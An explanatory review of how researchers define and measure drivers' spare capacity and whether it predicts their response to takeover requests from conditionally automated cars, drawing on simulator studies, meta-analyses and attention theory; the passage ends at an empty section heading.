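# Spare capacity as a predictor of driver response to takeover requests: how it is defined and measured

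## Takeover requests and the time drivers need

Spare capacity is the attention and ability people have left for one task while doing another. Researchers who study automated driving use it to predict how drivers will respond when a car that is driving itself signals that they must take back control. Drivers then have only seconds to act. Some look up, take the wheel and steer calmly around whatever is ahead, while others react late, or quickly but badly. If a measurement made just before the signal could distinguish these drivers, a car could give more time to those who need it.

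Most of the industry uses SAE International's scale, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but its driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to step in immediately. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as a certain type of road or speed, and the driver may look away. Anything the driver does in the meantime, such as reading or eating, is a non-driving task. When the car nears conditions it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on a screen, and the driver has to resume control. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), the person in the driver's seat is not legally the driver while such a system is on and has no duty to watch the road, but must be fit and qualified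 to drive and becomes the driver again when the request comes.

### Cars with conditional automation in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the first companies to sell Level 3 systems in Europe, were both leaving Level 3 for the time being in November 2026, according to the German trade magazine Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW does not offer its system in the facelifted 7 Series because too few customers wanted it, though development continues. Mercedes-Benz has dropped Level 3 from its new cars in the United States because it was too limited for real conditions, according to the Ukrainian site Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*. Its newer MB.Drive Assist Pro, which King (2026) calls a "Level 2++" system in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point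 Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, requires the driver to supervise it throughout. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that a Level 3 system was ready, then shelved it before it reached the market, according to the Chinese portal 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

China is moving the other way. The government has published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Planners in Guangdong are urging carmakers to seek approval for Level 3 models, according to Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026). At the start of December, BYD obtained a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). For now, takeover requests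 on public roads probably come mostly from test vehicles and from Mercedes-Benz and BMW cars that people already own. Drivers of Level 2 cars also have to take over at times, and some takeover experiments used Level 2 automation.

### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h while the driver reads a magazine, and a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane ahead. The car cannot deal with this alone, so it sounds a tone and shows a message. The driver hears the tone, understands what it means, looks up at the road, puts down the magazine, and returns their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. The driver then works out what is wrong, chooses between braking and changing lane, and makes a first deliberate input before the manoeuvre begins. In practice these steps overlap, since a driver can grip the wheel while still working out what the danger is.

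Takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. Some researchers instead stop timing when the driver's hands touch the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, argue for the first conscious input, usually measured as a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10% of its travel. They prefer this definition because getting the hands and feet into position takes about the same time from one situation to another and seems to be largely reflex. The first conscious input comes after some thought, which a driver's spare capacity should affect.

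The physical steps still take up much of the time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites a separate experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the steering wheel than to notice and understand the request. Small actions can also delay a driver. In the Department for Transport experiment, with 87 drivers in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University, some people who had been doing a puzzle stopped to put the lid back on the pen.

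### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the driver must have acted. With an obstacle in the lane, it is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's speed. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres every second, so a budget of 7 s puts the request about 233 metres before the obstacle. Gold and colleagues tested budgets of 5 and 7 s at this speed in 2013. With 7 s, drivers made their first input after 2.89 s on average, which left roughly 4 s for the manoeuvre. With 5 s, they made it sooner, after 2.10 s, but had less than 3 s left.

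Seven seconds has since become the common time budget in experiments, although the case for it is not strong. Liang and colleagues point out that Gold's drivers understood the situation poorly even with 7 s, and that Eriksson and Stanton doubted whether 7 s would satisfy most drivers in real takeovers. The studies Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend budgets from 5 to 15 s. The right budget also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found 7 s too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

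On the road the usual figure is higher. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 s, according to Liang's (2026) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping also sets 10 s. If the driver has not responded by then, the car brings itself to a safe stop. A car can give this much time only if it detects the problem early enough, as it can with roadworks or the end of a motorway. When the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, there may be almost no time to give, and Liang leaves such emergencies to automatic systems.

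### How widely takeover times vary

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The data are 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. They range from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s and a long tail of slow times. Because these are averages, individual drivers must differ by more than the range suggests. Liang and others later incorrectly described the data as 520 takeovers. The slowest average comes from an experiment with a 60 s countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

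Individual takeover times varied widely in the Department for Transport experiment. The fastest was 0.70 s, by a driver who had been drinking water, and the slowest was 24.40 s, by a driver who had been reading a magazine. Average times for the various activities were between about 3 and 5 s. Some drivers took longer than the 10 s that the regulation allows, and a few took as long as 15 s even with nothing to put down. The researchers had given drivers up to 30 s, had told them to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, and had not mentioned the 10 s rule, so a slow time may reflect caution as much as difficulty.

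Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded during field tests in California. Each manufacturer's average fell between 0.83 and 3.10 s. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 s from these data, less than half the average in the simulator studies, and they warn against applying simulator figures directly to real roads.

The average takeover time of 2.72 s is well within a time budget of 7 or 10 s, but it is a poor guide to safety because the drivers in danger are the unusually slow ones. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a slower average also tended to have a wider spread (the mean and standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82). The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, so the published figures are too short. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusions about crash risk or safe time budgets.

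Comparisons within single studies, in which only one thing changes at a time, show some of the causes. Holding a device added 1.33 s to takeover time on average, while looking at a film or a text with the hands free added only 0.29 s. Drivers were about 1 s faster at their second takeover than at their first. They responded 1.41 s faster to a request by sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though no more than five studies made either comparison. Drivers took 1.35 s longer when they had a long time budget than when they had a short one.

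That last result makes it harder to treat takeover time as a measure of ability. Zhang and colleagues explain it using Summala's work on braking in ordinary driving, which separated drivers' ability to react quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust the seat before they act. The effect of a longer time budget seems to level off. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues list, average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s for budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 s.

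### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver acts after the request. One common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed or course. Researchers also record steering, acceleration and braking, or ask drivers to rate their own performance. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in the literature and found no generally accepted standard. The indicators can also conflict. Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for everyone in the car.

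Drivers can take over quickly but badly, because the situations that force them to act fast are the dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with short time budgets or demanding tasks responded quickly and then braked or steered too hard. The measured takeover time can also end before the driver has finished with the other task. In University College London's study for the Department for Transport, only 12% of participants who had been playing Tetris on a handheld phone fully stopped the game and put the phone away when they took over, compared with 90% for magazine readers. The researchers describe the phone takeovers as quicker, but the average time was longer for the handheld phone (4.58 s) than for the magazine (4.33 s). A recorded takeover time of 4 s therefore doesn't show whether the driver has stopped the other task.

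Drivers may also act before they have situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Lu and colleagues showed people video clips of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants needed between 7 and 20 s of video to place the other vehicles, and 20 s or more to judge those vehicles' speeds relative to their own. If this carries over to real takeovers, most drivers make their first input well before they have full situation awareness. The eye-tracking data from the Department for Transport experiment fit this reading, since participants looked mainly at the road and the speedometer after the request and rarely at the mirrors.

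### Mental workload and the driver's free capacity

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited processing capacity that a task takes up. Researchers often raise it in a controlled way with an n-back task, in which the driver hears or sees a series of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one n steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters K, T, K, the driver responds at the second K. A higher n makes the task harder because the driver must hold more items in memory. The spoken version leaves the eyes free, so researchers can separate the effects of mental workload from those of looking away from the road.

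Mental load seems to affect takeover time less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found that memory tasks such as the n-back had no significant effect, with averages of 2.60 s with a task and 2.78 s without. Liang and colleagues conclude instead that demanding tasks tend to lengthen takeover time. An experiment they list, by Körber and colleagues, suggests that both could be partly right, because a mental task may lengthen takeover time but by less than dense traffic does. Among younger drivers, a phone conversation in light traffic lengthened the average from 2.58 to 2.76 s, while dense traffic without a conversation lengthened it to 3.52 s.

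The meta-analysis covers only how quickly drivers respond, but workload may impair the manoeuvre that follows. A driver absorbed in a memory task can still grab the wheel within 3 s and then make a poor decision. The effect of a task also depends on the driver and the road, because the same phone call may leave one person plenty of attention for an empty motorway and another too little for a crowded one. The practical question is whether the capacity a driver has left for driving at the moment of the request predicts how the takeover will go.

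## What spare capacity means

Researchers calculate the capacity a driver has left for driving in at least four ways. All four are subtractions, but they subtract different things, in different units and at different moments, so the same driver can have plenty of spare capacity by one calculation and none by another. The comparison below uses illustrative numbers for the driver from the earlier example, who is reading a magazine at 120 km/h when the car sounds a takeover request 7 s before it would reach a broken-down vehicle.

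### Attention left over from another task

The oldest meaning of spare capacity comes from the psychology of attention. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, trace it to Kahneman, who proposed in 1973 that a person has a single, limited pool of attention to divide among tasks. Two tasks interfere when together they demand more attention than the person has. Spare capacity is the attention left over from the main task, so if reading takes 60% of a driver's attention, 40% is spare. In ordinary driving, the main task is driving, and the spare attention might go to a phone call. In conditional automation, the main task might be reading a magazine, and the spare attention is for the road.

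In this theory, mental workload is the share of the pool in use, and spare capacity is the share left over. If the pool has a fixed size, knowing one share gives the other. Task performance doesn't directly reveal either one. Someone whose task takes 40% of their attention can do it as well as someone whose task takes 80%, because neither has run out of attention. Norman and Bobrow added that poor information can also limit performance. A driver in thick fog may have attention to spare and still not see the vehicle ahead.

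Wickens noted that in some experiments people did two tasks together perfectly well even when one became harder, which should not happen if both draw on a single pool of resources. He therefore proposed several separate pools. In his model, seeing and hearing use different resources, as do processing verbal and spatial information. Perceiving and thinking also use different resources from choosing and making a response. Two tasks interfere to the extent that they are difficult and need the same pools.

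If Wickens is right, a driver can have spare capacity of one kind but not another. The magazine reader's hearing is free, so the tone should get through, but the eyes are busy and driving needs them. A driver listening to an audiobook has free eyes but busy hearing. The choice of non-driving task in an experiment therefore determines which kind of capacity is used up. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 57 drivers each went through nine takeovers while doing an n-back task. The items were the positions of a blue box, and drivers responded by pressing a button. This task is visual, spatial and manual, as driving is, so it should interfere with driving more than a spoken n-back task of the same difficulty.

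Young and Stanton report that the choice between the two theories depends partly on the setting. Liao and Moray, for example, considered the multiple-pool model better when people do exactly two tasks in a laboratory. They considered the single-channel model more useful in real situations, which usually involve more than two tasks. That may be why driving researchers often still treat spare capacity as a single quantity.

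Both theories deal with tasks that people do at the same time, whereas a takeover request is an instruction to stop one task and start another. If the reader puts the magazine down at once, the 60% of attention it occupied becomes available for driving. The 40% measured beforehand then shows only how much attention was free for noticing the request and occasionally checking the traffic. It is a better guide to the manoeuvre itself when drivers are slow to stop the other task, like the people who kept their Tetris game running in the University College London study.

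### Capability minus demand

The Delft researchers take their definition from the traffic psychologist Fuller, whose task-capability interface model, first published in 2000, describes ordinary driving. Task capability starts with basics such as reaction time, and training and experience add to them. Together these make up the driver's competence, the most that the driver could manage. Fatigue, alcohol, strong emotion or low motivation then take something away, and what remains is the driver's capability at that moment. Task demand depends on the road, the weather, other road users, and the car's own characteristics, speed and position. Spare capacity is the difference between them:

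spare capacity = task capability − task demand

Demand can be subtracted from capability because Fuller treats it as the minimum capability a driver needs to keep control. Driving gets worse as demand approaches capability. Once demand exceeds capability, the driver loses control and a collision follows unless the driver is lucky, for instance if someone else gets out of the way. If the magazine reader has a capability of 8 on some scale and steering round the broken-down vehicle demands 5, the margin is 3. After a bad night's sleep, the same driver's capability might be 6, and dense traffic might raise the demand to 7, leaving the driver one point short.

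No such scale exists for the actual margin, and Fuller's account of how drivers behave relies on the margin they feel. Drivers keep the difficulty of driving within a range they find acceptable, mainly by changing speed. Fuller originally argued that they respond to difficulty rather than crash risk because they prefer speeds below the point at which they think a crash is even slightly likely, so an estimate of that likelihood can't be what holds them back. But Fuller, McHugh and Pender later showed people videos of roads, altered so that the speed rose in steps of 5 mph, and found that ratings of difficulty and of how risky it felt both rose steadily with speed, with a correlation of 0.81. Fuller then reworked the theory around the feeling of risk, though Summala suspects that the participants did not distinguish between the two words. If Fuller is right, drivers who report how much spare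 capacity they had are partly reporting how uneasy they felt.

Drivers can also overestimate their margin. Inexperienced drivers are the most likely to underestimate how difficult driving is, according to the Department for Transport's *The Conditions for Inappropriate High Speed* (2009), a review of research from 1995 to 2006. This weakens any prediction based on drivers' own judgements, because those who most need extra time may not realise they need it.

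Psychologists have also objected that Fuller's theory is hard to disprove. Fuller has not fixed how wide the acceptable range is, so when a driver fails to react to a harder road, a defender can always reply that the road was still within that driver's range. Carsten objects that the theory deals almost entirely with speed and the car's path as the means by which drivers control demand. This is a practical problem in conditional automation, because the car chooses both until the takeover request. The driver cannot slow down beforehand to restore a margin, and demand jumps within a second or so from almost nothing to whatever the scene requires. Braking is the driver's first chance to reduce it, so some of the hard braking that researchers count as poor takeover quality may come from drivers who are sensibly giving themselves more time.

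Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time*, thus used only part of Fuller's theory when they applied it to takeovers. They define perceived task demand as the driver's assessment of how complex it is to resume control in a particular scenario, and perceived capability as the driver's assessment of their ability to do so at that moment. Perceived spare capacity is capability minus demand. Drivers rated both on five-point scales after each takeover, so the difference can range from −4 to +4. The researchers adapted the questionnaire from established workload and driving-skill scales. If the magazine reader rates capability at 3.6 and demand at 3.2, perceived spare capacity is 0.4. A score of zero does not mark the point at which the driver loses control, because the two ratings come from different statements and have only their 1-to-5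 range in common.

It is also unclear whether a non-driving task such as reading lowers capability by taking up attention or raises demand by giving the driver one more thing to deal with. In the Delft data, a harder n-back task generally went with both higher perceived demand and lower perceived capability. Liang and colleagues suggest that drivers may have regarded the n-back task as part of the takeover. If so, subtracting perceived demand from perceived capability may count the same distraction twice.

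### Spare attention inside situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor developed for aircrew, contains another subtraction. After an event, people rate the demand on their attention (D), the supply of attention they could bring to it (S), and their understanding of the situation (U). Their score for situation awareness (SA) is

SA = U − (D − S)

or, with the brackets removed, U + (S − D). The last part, supply minus demand, is spare attention. With ratings from 1 to 7, suppose the magazine reader gives 5 for understanding, 6 for demand and 4 for supply. Spare attention is −2 and the SART score is 3.

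One more point of spare attention raises the score as much as one more point of understanding, so drivers in different states can get the same score. Another driver who rates understanding at 2, demand at 3 and supply at 4 also scores 3. That driver was comfortable but had little idea of what was happening, while the reader understood the scene fairly well but was overstretched.

Situation awareness, defined as perceiving, understanding and anticipating, does not include spare attention. Attention helps a driver reach it, but a driver can have one without the other. A relaxed driver with plenty of spare attention may not know that a lorry is coming up behind because they have not looked in the mirror. An experienced driver in heavy traffic may know where every vehicle is but have no attention to spare. The two also take different amounts of time to gain, since a driver can free up attention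 instantly by dropping a task, but people in the experiment by Lu and colleagues needed at least 7 s of video to place the surrounding vehicles.

This overlap matters when researchers compare the two ideas. Liang, Kästle and colleagues test whether situation awareness or spare capacity better predicts how a takeover goes. They count SART's spare attention as a measure of situation awareness, and capability minus demand as a measure of spare capacity. But a driver who reports having more attention than the situation demanded is saying nearly the same thing as one who reports having more capability than it demanded. Some of the predictive power attributed to situation awareness could therefore come from spare capacity. The researchers do enter understanding, alertness before the request and the ability to anticipate the next steps as separate variables, so a reader can at least look at spare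 attention on its own.

### Driver availability, measured in seconds

*Understanding and applying the concept of Driver availability in automated driving* (Marberger, Mielenz and colleagues, 2018) dealt with conditional automation from the start. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes that paper's concept of driver availability as the time budget minus the time the driver needs for a safe takeover. If the magazine reader needs 5 s, availability is 7 − 5 = 2 s. If traffic raises the time needed to 8 s, availability is −1 s and the car should have issued the takeover request earlier.

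Measuring spare capacity in seconds solves the problem of the missing scale. The time available and the time needed have the same unit, zero means they are equal, and a car could use the result to issue the request sooner. However, the time needed always has to be predicted, because the car needs the figure before the driver has taken over. Observed takeover times are an imperfect basis for this prediction because, as Zhang and colleagues found, drivers take longer when they have more time. A prediction based on unhurried takeovers would therefore overestimate how much time the driver needs.

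The result also depends on what counts as the end of a takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint use a similar quantity, the takeover buffer, which is the time budget minus the takeover time. They divide it into a safety buffer, which runs from the driver's first conscious input to the end of the evasive action, and a comfort buffer, which is the time left after that. If the magazine reader makes a first input after 3 s and finishes the necessary braking or lane change after 5 s, the takeover buffer is 4 s, split into a 2 s safety buffer and a 2 s comfort buffer. The same driver therefore has 2 s of availability but a 4 s takeover buffer.

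Availability covers more than attention. A driver with a laptop on their knees may have been watching the road and still need several seconds to free their hands. In *When does the driver feel ready to drive again after automated driving?*, Scatturin, Erbach and Baumann (2021) asked simulator participants, after a takeover, when they had felt ready to drive again. The answers suggest that availability depends on the situation and on how the person experiences it, and that movement, time, vision and thinking all affect it. Many researchers use the word more loosely than Marberger and colleagues do. The international standards body ISO (2020) has a single heading for "driver readiness/availability" in its report, and "readiness" often means general fitness to take over rather than a number of seconds.

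### How the four calculations can disagree

The magazine reader has a different amount to spare on each calculation.

| Meaning | What is subtracted from what | Unit | Moment | Magazine reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention left over | Total attention minus the attention that reading takes | Share of total attention | While reading, before the request | 40% |
| Perceived spare capacity | Rated capability minus rated demand | Rating points, −4 to +4 | Start of the takeover, rated afterwards | +0.4 |
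| Spare attention in SART | Rated supply of attention minus rated demand on it | Rating points, −6 to +6 on seven-point scales | The takeover, rated afterwards | −2 |
| Driver availability | Time budget minus time needed | Seconds | When the request comes, predicted beforehand | 2 s |

These results can all be correct. The reader can be short of attention and still feel capable overall, because capability includes skills such as changing lane smoothly, which an experienced driver does with little thought. The two seconds of availability don't measure how hard the reader had to concentrate during the other five.

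The choice between the actual and the perceived margin depends on what researchers hope to predict. The actual margin should determine whether a manoeuvre succeeds, while the perceived margin should have more influence on what drivers choose to do, such as whether they brake first or swerve straight away, and on how satisfied they are afterwards. Fuller's model contains both, but drivers' ratings capture only the perceived one. Timing also matters, because a car would need its estimate before the request, and ratings given after a takeover may partly reflect how well it went.

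Spare capacity also differs from workload when drivers differ in capability, because workload is the proportion of capability in use and Fuller's spare capacity is capability minus demand. Suppose one driver has a capability of 8 and faces a demand of 6, while another has a capability of 4 and faces a demand of 3. Both have a workload of 75%, but the first has 2 points to spare and the second has 1. If a car appears in the next lane and adds 1.5 points of demand, the first driver copes and the second loses control. *In search of the redline* (Young, 2021) notes that decades of research have produced no real consensus on what mental workload is, so not every author would accept defining it as a proportion.

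### When an easy task shrinks capacity

Drivers may struggle to take over from automation even when almost nothing is taking up their attention and they seem to have the most spare capacity. *Automotive automation* (Young and Stanton, 1997) reported from early simulator work that automation reduced drivers' workload, and that a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively reclaim control when the automation failed. If total capacity were fixed, the lower workload should have left them better able to cope.

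In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton explain this by dropping the assumption that capacity is fixed. Their malleable attentional resources theory holds that the pool of attention shrinks to fit what a task requires. Suppose a driver's full pool is 10. Driving by hand takes 6 and keeps the pool at 7, while watching an automated car takes 2 and lets the pool shrink to 3. An emergency that requires 5 would then exceed the driver's capacity when watching the automated car, but not when driving by hand. If the pool stayed at 10, the driver watching would have 8 to spare. The theory also implies that performance is best at medium levels of demand, because too little work shrinks the pool and too much exceeds it.

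There is little direct evidence that capacity shrinks when workload is low. Young and Stanton gave drivers a second task and divided the number of correct answers by the time spent looking at it. They treated this attention ratio as a sign of capacity, and it rose and fell with workload, as the theory predicts. However, drivers with little else to do may look at the second task for longer without working harder at it, which would lower the ratio even if their capacity stayed the same.

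Other explanations also fit the failed takeovers. Drivers with little to do may not make the effort they need, as Desmond and Hoyes suggested, or they may trust the automation too much or lose track of the traffic. Young and Stanton prefer their own account because it needs fewer assumptions, but they acknowledge that they did not consider most of the alternatives in detail. Young has since suggested that the theory, and perhaps the problem of having too little to do, may apply only to automation. That would seriously limit it as a general theory of attention, but it matters less here because a takeover always follows automation.

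For conditional automation, the theory suggests that the magazine reader may be better prepared to take over than the bored driver, because reading keeps some attentional capacity in use. The benefit may depend on the task. Young and Stanton expect the relevant pool of capacity to shrink, so if there are several pools, as Wickens proposed, reading would maintain verbal capacity more than the visual and spatial capacity that steering needs. A task that resembles driving might maintain that visual and spatial capacity, but it would also compete most with driving if the driver were slow to put the task aside.

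If a driver's capacity shrinks when workload is low, every measurement of spare capacity would be harder to interpret. A second task added to measure the driver's free attention also raises workload, and so may enlarge the pool it is meant to measure. Young and Stanton conclude that such tasks can still show which of two driving tasks is easier, but not how much capacity either one uses. A bored driver's own ratings may be no better, because nothing before the request would reveal that the pool has shrunk. The theory's importance for takeovers depends mainly on how fast capacity recovers. If it recovers within a second of the request, a bored driver loses little, but if it takes half a minute, a time budget of 7 or 10 s ends long before capacity has fully recovered. Young and Stanton say only that capacity can change in the relatively short term.

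## Measuring spare capacity with a second task

Researchers can measure how much attention a task leaves free by giving people a second task to do at the same time. According to *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, this method has the longest history of any workload measure. People first do a simple second task alone to set a baseline. They then do it together with the main task, under instructions to keep the main task going and give the second only the attention that remains. The further their performance on the second task falls below the baseline, the less spare capacity the main task leaves.

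Suppose the magazine reader has to press a button whenever a small light comes on. The reader takes 270 ms to respond when idle and 450 ms while reading. The extra 180 ms suggests that reading uses attention the button task needs. If texting adds 270 ms, it probably leaves less attention free than reading does. Researchers can only compare tasks this way. They can't convert a delay into a percentage of attention, because nobody knows how many milliseconds correspond to a tenth of a person's attention.

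### What the method assumes

The comparison works only if people keep doing the main task as well as they would without the second one. A reader who skims the magazine while waiting for the light will press the button quickly, and reading will look easier than it is.

Young and Stanton (2007), in *Miles away*, tested whether instructions are enough to keep a second task from interfering with driving. Sixteen students followed a car at 70 mph in a simulator, sometimes with a second task on the screen. In the spatial task, they judged whether two stick figures, one of them often rotated, held the same flags. In the verbal task, they judged whether a statement such as "A is before B" matched a pair of letters. Young and Stanton told the students to attend to these tasks only when they felt they had time. Even so, the students left their lane more often with either task than in their first drive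 without one, and the verbal task also made their distance from the car ahead less steady.

Young and Stanton conclude that the spatial task did not harm driving, which is hard to reconcile with the lane data. They suggest the problem was that the students steered and answered with the same hands, not that the task took their attention. The students also rated driving as more work when they had a second task, although they were told to rate only the driving. Young and Stanton think comparisons between conditions remain valid because the ratings rose consistently across conditions.

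The method also assumes that both tasks draw on the same resources. If people have several separate pools of attention, as Wickens proposed, a second task measures only the capacity left in the pools it uses. Young and Stanton cite an experiment by Baber in which people controlling a system by voice responded faster to a spatial second task than to a verbal one, presumably because speaking commands had used up verbal capacity. Using only the spatial task would have made controlling the system by voice seem almost effortless.

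Choosing a second task that resembles the main one solves this problem but makes interference more likely. Verwey and Veltman found that a visual second task detected short peaks in drivers' workload well, but drivers also made more steering corrections while doing it. Zeitlin gave drivers a listening task on real roads. They did worse on it as traffic grew denser, but their driving didn't suffer, perhaps because people protect their driving more carefully when they could really crash.

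### The detection response task

The standard second task in driving research is the detection response task, which ISO (2016) defines in standard 17488. A signal starts at random intervals of 3 to 5 s, so that participants can't anticipate it, and lasts up to 1 s. Participants press a button as soon as they notice it. A press between 100 and 2,500 ms after the signal starts counts as a hit. Slower responses and fewer hits indicate higher cognitive load, by which ISO means demand for mental operations such as planning, making decisions and holding information in memory.

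The signal can be a red light on a stalk in front of one eye, a light further away in the forward view, or a vibration on the skin. The light on the stalk moves with the head, so people don't miss it by looking away from the road. People respond faster to vibration than to light, so the choice of signal affects the results. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, advise against a light when the task under study is visual. They favour a sound, which people respond to fastest, although the standard doesn't include it.

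A slow response doesn't necessarily mean that capacity is short. Castro, Strayer and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Workload Measurement and Modeling Under Divided Attention*, examined this with a model in which the brain gathers evidence that a signal has appeared until it has enough to act. On average,

response time = t + b/v

where v is the rate at which evidence builds up, b is the amount the person requires, and t is the time for registering the signal and moving the finger. With t = 0.15 s, b = 1 and v = 5 per second, the response takes 0.35 s. If a phone call cuts v to 4, the response takes 0.40 s. But it also takes 0.40 s if v stays at 5 and the person becomes more cautious, raising b to 1.25. Only the fall in v is a sign of limited capacity.

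The researchers separated the effects of capacity and caution by fitting the model to whole distributions of response times, rather than to averages, which combine the two. When participants in a driving-like task counted backwards in threes, v fell, as the capacity explanation predicts. But b also rose, so part of the delay came from caution.

The detection response task also takes some attention itself. In a simulator study that Stojmenova and Sodnik describe, drivers held their speed less steadily and took longer to finish a memory task when they had to respond to a light or a vibration. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, did not change significantly. Castro and colleagues report an effect on steering in a sensitive laboratory test, but consider it usually too small to matter in real driving.

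### When nobody is steering

In conditional automation the driver does not steer, so the non-driving task becomes the main task, and the second task measures how absorbed the driver is in it. A driver who responds slowly to the second task while reading a magazine has little attention left over from reading, whatever the road conditions.

In *Effects of non-driving related tasks on mental workload and take-over times*, Müller, Fernandes-Estrela, Hetfleisch and colleagues (2021) applied the method this way and compared the results with takeover times. Their 56 participants, aged 19 to 59, sat in a stationary simulator at the Technical University of Darmstadt while the car drove itself through a city. Each participant read a text, listened to a travel podcast, watched a science programme, texted with the experimenter about subjects such as holidays, and watched the ride without another task.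 Participants earned more if they answered at least half of the questions about the content, which gave them a reason to keep attending to the non-driving task.

The drive for each activity lasted about 19 minutes and had separate parts for heart recordings, the detection response task and a takeover. In the detection part, a light near the left eye came on every 3 to 5 s for about 2 minutes, or roughly 30 times per activity, and participants responded by pressing a button on the door's armrest. In the takeover part, the car was travelling at about 50 km/h on a straight road with no other traffic when a tone, a projected symbol and a vibrating seat signalled the driver to take over, with an obstacle 6 s ahead. The researchers measured the time to the first steering movement of at least 3 degrees or brake movement of at least 10%.

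The study compared activities by average response time, treating a longer time as less spare capacity. It did not calculate an amount of spare capacity. The 268 ms baseline came from participants responding to the light with the simulator paused and nothing else to do.

| Activity | Response to the light | Slower than baseline by | Lights detected | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 537 ms | 269 ms | 94% | 1.49 s |
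| Reading | 455 ms | 188 ms | 97% | 1.64 s |
| Watching a programme | 362 ms | 94 ms | almost 100% | 1.48 s |
| Listening | 347 ms | 79 ms | 100% | 1.10 s |
| Watching the ride | 336 ms | 69 ms | 99% | 1.11 s |

Texting and reading left the least spare capacity. Listening did not differ significantly from watching the programme or watching the ride. Participants were slowest to take over after reading and fastest after listening or watching the ride.

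Across all the activities, people who responded more slowly to the light also took longer to take over. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, with response times explaining 10.3% of the variation in takeover times. Predicting each driver's takeover time from these responses would make the typical error only about 5% smaller than assuming the average for everyone. The analysis also seems to treat about 270 pairs of measurements as independent, although each person contributed up to five, so the evidence is weaker than 270 independent pairs would provide.

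Where drivers were looking appears to explain their takeover times better than how quickly they responded to the light. Participants took 0.38 s longer to take over when watching the programme than when listening to the podcast, although they responded to the light almost equally fast during both. They responded to the light 175 ms more slowly while texting than while watching the programme, yet took over equally quickly. The three activities with slow takeovers all draw the eyes to a tablet, while the two with fast takeovers leave drivers free to watch the road.

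The result for texting may also overstate how much thought texting takes. ISO warns that people who press keys about once a second or more may be slow to press the response button because their hands are busy. Reading and texting can also draw the eyes away from the light, which is why Stojmenova and Sodnik would have chosen a different signal. These delays might help predict takeovers, since busy hands and eyes slow a driver too, but they mean the test no longer measures spare attention alone.

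Müller and colleagues also report that the slowest tenth of drivers needed at least 3.42 s to take over from texting, against 2.48 s from reading, but these figures don't reliably show which task is more dangerous for slow drivers. The average for texting was 1.49 s, so a slowest tenth at 3.42 s or more would require a standard deviation of at least 0.64 s, and the paper gives 0.28 s.

### Too much to do or too little

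Participants who only watched the ride were still 69 ms slower than the baseline. Müller and colleagues interpret this as added workload, but boredom could have the same effect. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, notes that people respond slowly both when they are overloaded and when they have so little to do that their attention drifts. In an experiment on real motorways, reported in *Underload on the Road*, drivers responded more slowly with partial automation than when driving themselves, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. Biondi and his coauthors attributed slow responses of this kind to lost vigilance, while other researchers have attributed slow responses in their own studies to the extra work of supervising the car.

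The difference between the two explanations matters for a takeover because an overloaded driver needs less to do before the request, while a bored one may need more. Biondi recommends adding other evidence, such as drivers' own ratings or recordings of brain activity. Ratings did not resolve this in Darmstadt, where participants rated texting as less demanding than reading, listening or watching the programme. Müller and colleagues think this was because participants enjoyed texting.

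### Capacity before and after the request

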